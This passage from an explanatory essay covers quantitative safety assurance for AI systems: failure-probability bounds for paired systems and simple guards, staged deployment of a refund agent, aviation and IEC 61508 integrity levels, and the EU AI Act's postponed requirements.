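It also requires that either system can produce a safe outcome without the other. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005 that lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling fuel transfer issued the right commands but couldn't send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, so the device couldn't protect the aircraft independently.

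Both systems may also share a cause of failure, such as a wrong requirement or a broken sensor. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for this:

P(both fail) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value for C, which doubles the bound in the example to about one in 50,000. If engineers reduce p_A and p_B further, C soon makes up most of the bound. With both at 0.0001, their product is one in 100 million, but the bound is still about one in 100,000.

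Nobody knows p_A or p_B exactly, and an assessor who watches the complex system fail may start to doubt the people who wrote the requirements for both systems. The term C is meant to account for such shared doubts. An alternative is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that p_A is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that p_B is below 0.0001, they can be 85% confident that the pair's failure probability is below one in 100 million.

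Evidence that a guard is perfect comes from a precise specification, a proof or thorough review, and tests without a failure. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for p_B, the probability that the guard is imperfect, but acknowledge that assessors had no experience estimating such probabilities. A single failure in the final tests disproves the claim of perfection, and engineers then have to replace the guard.

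A guard can also act when it shouldn't. Shutting down a reactor needlessly is expensive, and blocking a valid refund annoys a customer. Littlewood and Rushby therefore multiply the rate of each type of failure by the harm it does and add the results, so a guard counts as an improvement only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

A second learned model is very unlikely to be a possibly perfect guard. It would almost certainly misjudge at least one of the requests customers might send, so p_B is close to 1 and adding the model barely lowers the failure probability given by the formula. A model that checks refunds may still catch many mistakes, but the owner has to measure how often both models fail on the same request. Showing that this happens at most once in 100,000 requests would take 300,000 tests without a joint failure.

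Such a model can still be useful between the agent and a simpler guard. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this arrangement to a nuclear plant, where a limitation system acts to correct problems before they trigger an emergency shutdown. The safety claim depends on the shutdown system, but the limitation system makes disruptive shutdowns rarer. They also suggest choosing tasks that a simple guard can supervise. For example, conventional navigation equipment can keep an AI-controlled drone inside a permitted area, and a self-driving shuttle on its own enclosed track doesn't need to recognise pedestrians.

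### Staged deployment

Developers can collect some of the evidence after launch by starting with a few copies of a system, watching for failures, and expanding as the record grows. The 2021 paper *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* sets out the mathematics of this approach for self-driving cars. The aim is moderate confidence that accidents will be unlikely in the early phases, because nobody can show that the cars meet the required lifetime safety before they are in extensive use.

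Bloomfield and Rushby apply the idea to a system that must eventually run for a billion hours. In its first year, a small fleet might run for only 100,000 hours. If engineers are already 95% confident that the design has no faults, then under conservative Bayesian inference, 10,000 hours of testing without failure are enough to support 100,000 hours of operation. If the first year also passes without failure, that record supports a larger fleet in the second year. If each stage increases the hours of experience tenfold, five stages are enough to get from 10,000 hours to a billion.

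Without that initial confidence, the method works very badly. A system with n clean hours and no other evidence in its favour has a 90% chance of getting through only another n/9 hours. If developers insist on at least a 90% chance at every stage, they need about 109 stages to reach a billion hours. The chance of completing all of them without a failure is

10,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 in 100,000

Each expansion looks fairly safe, but the whole plan is almost certain to end in a failure.

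Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, objects to staged deployment on public roads. In *SCSC Talk* (2022), he argues that relying on a growing record of clean driving exposes other road users to undue risk, and that releasing software updates in phases does too. The slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), conclude that tests without a human driver in the car are unsafe and that a staged approach won't make them safe. Koopman would base confidence on the safety case, the structured argument for why a system is safe, instead of on miles driven.

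Bloomfield and Rushby agree that failure-free operation isn't enough by itself, but say that Koopman accepts the method when it starts from justified confidence. They concede that early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but consider this ethical because the risk is tolerable at every stage and falls as experience accumulates. However, in his talk Koopman also rejects arguments that a system is "probably perfect", so the disagreement may be wider than they suggest. Much depends on whether anyone can justify 95% confidence in a car that uses neural networks for perception.

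Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, think developers are unlikely to be able to show before launch that their cars will cause less harm than human drivers. They also consider it too expensive to repeat full-scale road tests for every update. They propose a decision process that allows for this uncertainty, doesn't require conclusive evidence before launch, and uses feedback from the field. They consider a strong safety culture essential.

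Much of this dispute doesn't apply to the refund agent. Its owner can't claim that the agent is probably perfect, but can make early failures cheap, and the shop bears most of the cost. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the owner can launch the agent with a $100 limit on refunds and stay within budget. If staff then grade 100 randomly chosen requests a day and find no failures, the total reaches 5,700 after 27 days, and the owner can raise the limit to $200. If they find one failure, the total must reach at least 9,000 before the owner raises the limit.

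This plan works only if the early requests resemble the later ones. Under the $100 limit, staff decide the larger claims, so the agent's clean record doesn't cover them. The owner can fix this by having the agent recommend a decision on each larger claim and grading its recommendations, while a person still makes the payment. The owner would also have to repeat the testing for a new version of the model before giving it the higher limit.

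### Severity in safety standards

Aviation regulators set the maximum failure rate according to the worst effect of the failure. A major failure, which noticeably reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a hazardous failure, which may seriously injure or kill a few people, and once in a billion hours for a catastrophic one.

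Littlewood and Rushby derive the last figure in a way that resembles the shop's budget. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten critical systems with ten possible catastrophic failures each, the fleet has about a billion opportunities for a catastrophe. Keeping the expected number of catastrophes to around one over the fleet's lifetime means limiting each type of failure to one in a billion hours.

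The software standard DO-178C assigns software a level based on how severe its failure would be, and requires more rigorous development for more severe failures. Daniels and Tudor point out that the standard explicitly warns against reading this level as a failure rate.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, does attach numbers to its four safety integrity levels. For systems that act only on demand, an annex also gives the number of demands without a failure needed to qualify existing software:

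| Safety integrity level | Failure probability per demand | Clean demands needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 300 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 300,000 |

The refund agent's 3,000 clean tests match the figure for level 2 but wouldn't qualify the agent for that level, because the annex is only guidance and sets further conditions.

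Daniels and Tudor reject such calculations for most software. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. A program with a counter that overflows might work 65,535 times in a row and fail on the next run. A long record without failures can therefore be misleading when the tests leave out a condition that will occur in use. This objection is weaker for tests that deliberately cover different dates and long-running sessions, but testers have to think of those conditions first. An agent that stores notes from earlier conversations needs this kind of testing too, because its behaviour may change as the notes accumulate.

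The failure rate required of software also depends on what else protects against the harm. Littlewood explains that software requirements come from a safety analysis of the wider system. The target for Sizewell B's primary software was a modest one failure in 1,000 demands, but the hard-wired system backed it up.

No comparable scale exists for AI, though Bloomfield and Rushby offer a rough one, from one failure in 1,000 for weak assurance to one in a trillion for existential risks. They call these figures speculative because the right values depend on how many systems are in use and how much harm each can do.

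### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest requirements for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. The refund agent would probably not be classed as high-risk.

Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, and ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also test each system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they set in advance to suit its purpose. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and the article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

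The two articles therefore allow both kinds of bound, but neither sets a numerical failure rate. A single rate for all high-risk systems would make little sense, because the tolerable rate depends on how harmful a failure would be and on what else limits the harm. The lack of an equivalent to aviation's severity classes is a more serious gap, because two providers of similar systems could choose very different thresholds. Under Levy and Perl's certification proposal, a public authority would set the threshold instead.

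These requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, the European standards bodies had missed their deadline for the technical standards that support the Act. Once the EU formally recognises such standards, providers who follow them are legally presumed to comply. Levy and Perl wrote in April 2026 that developers still had no established method for producing the quantitative evidence an assessment would need.
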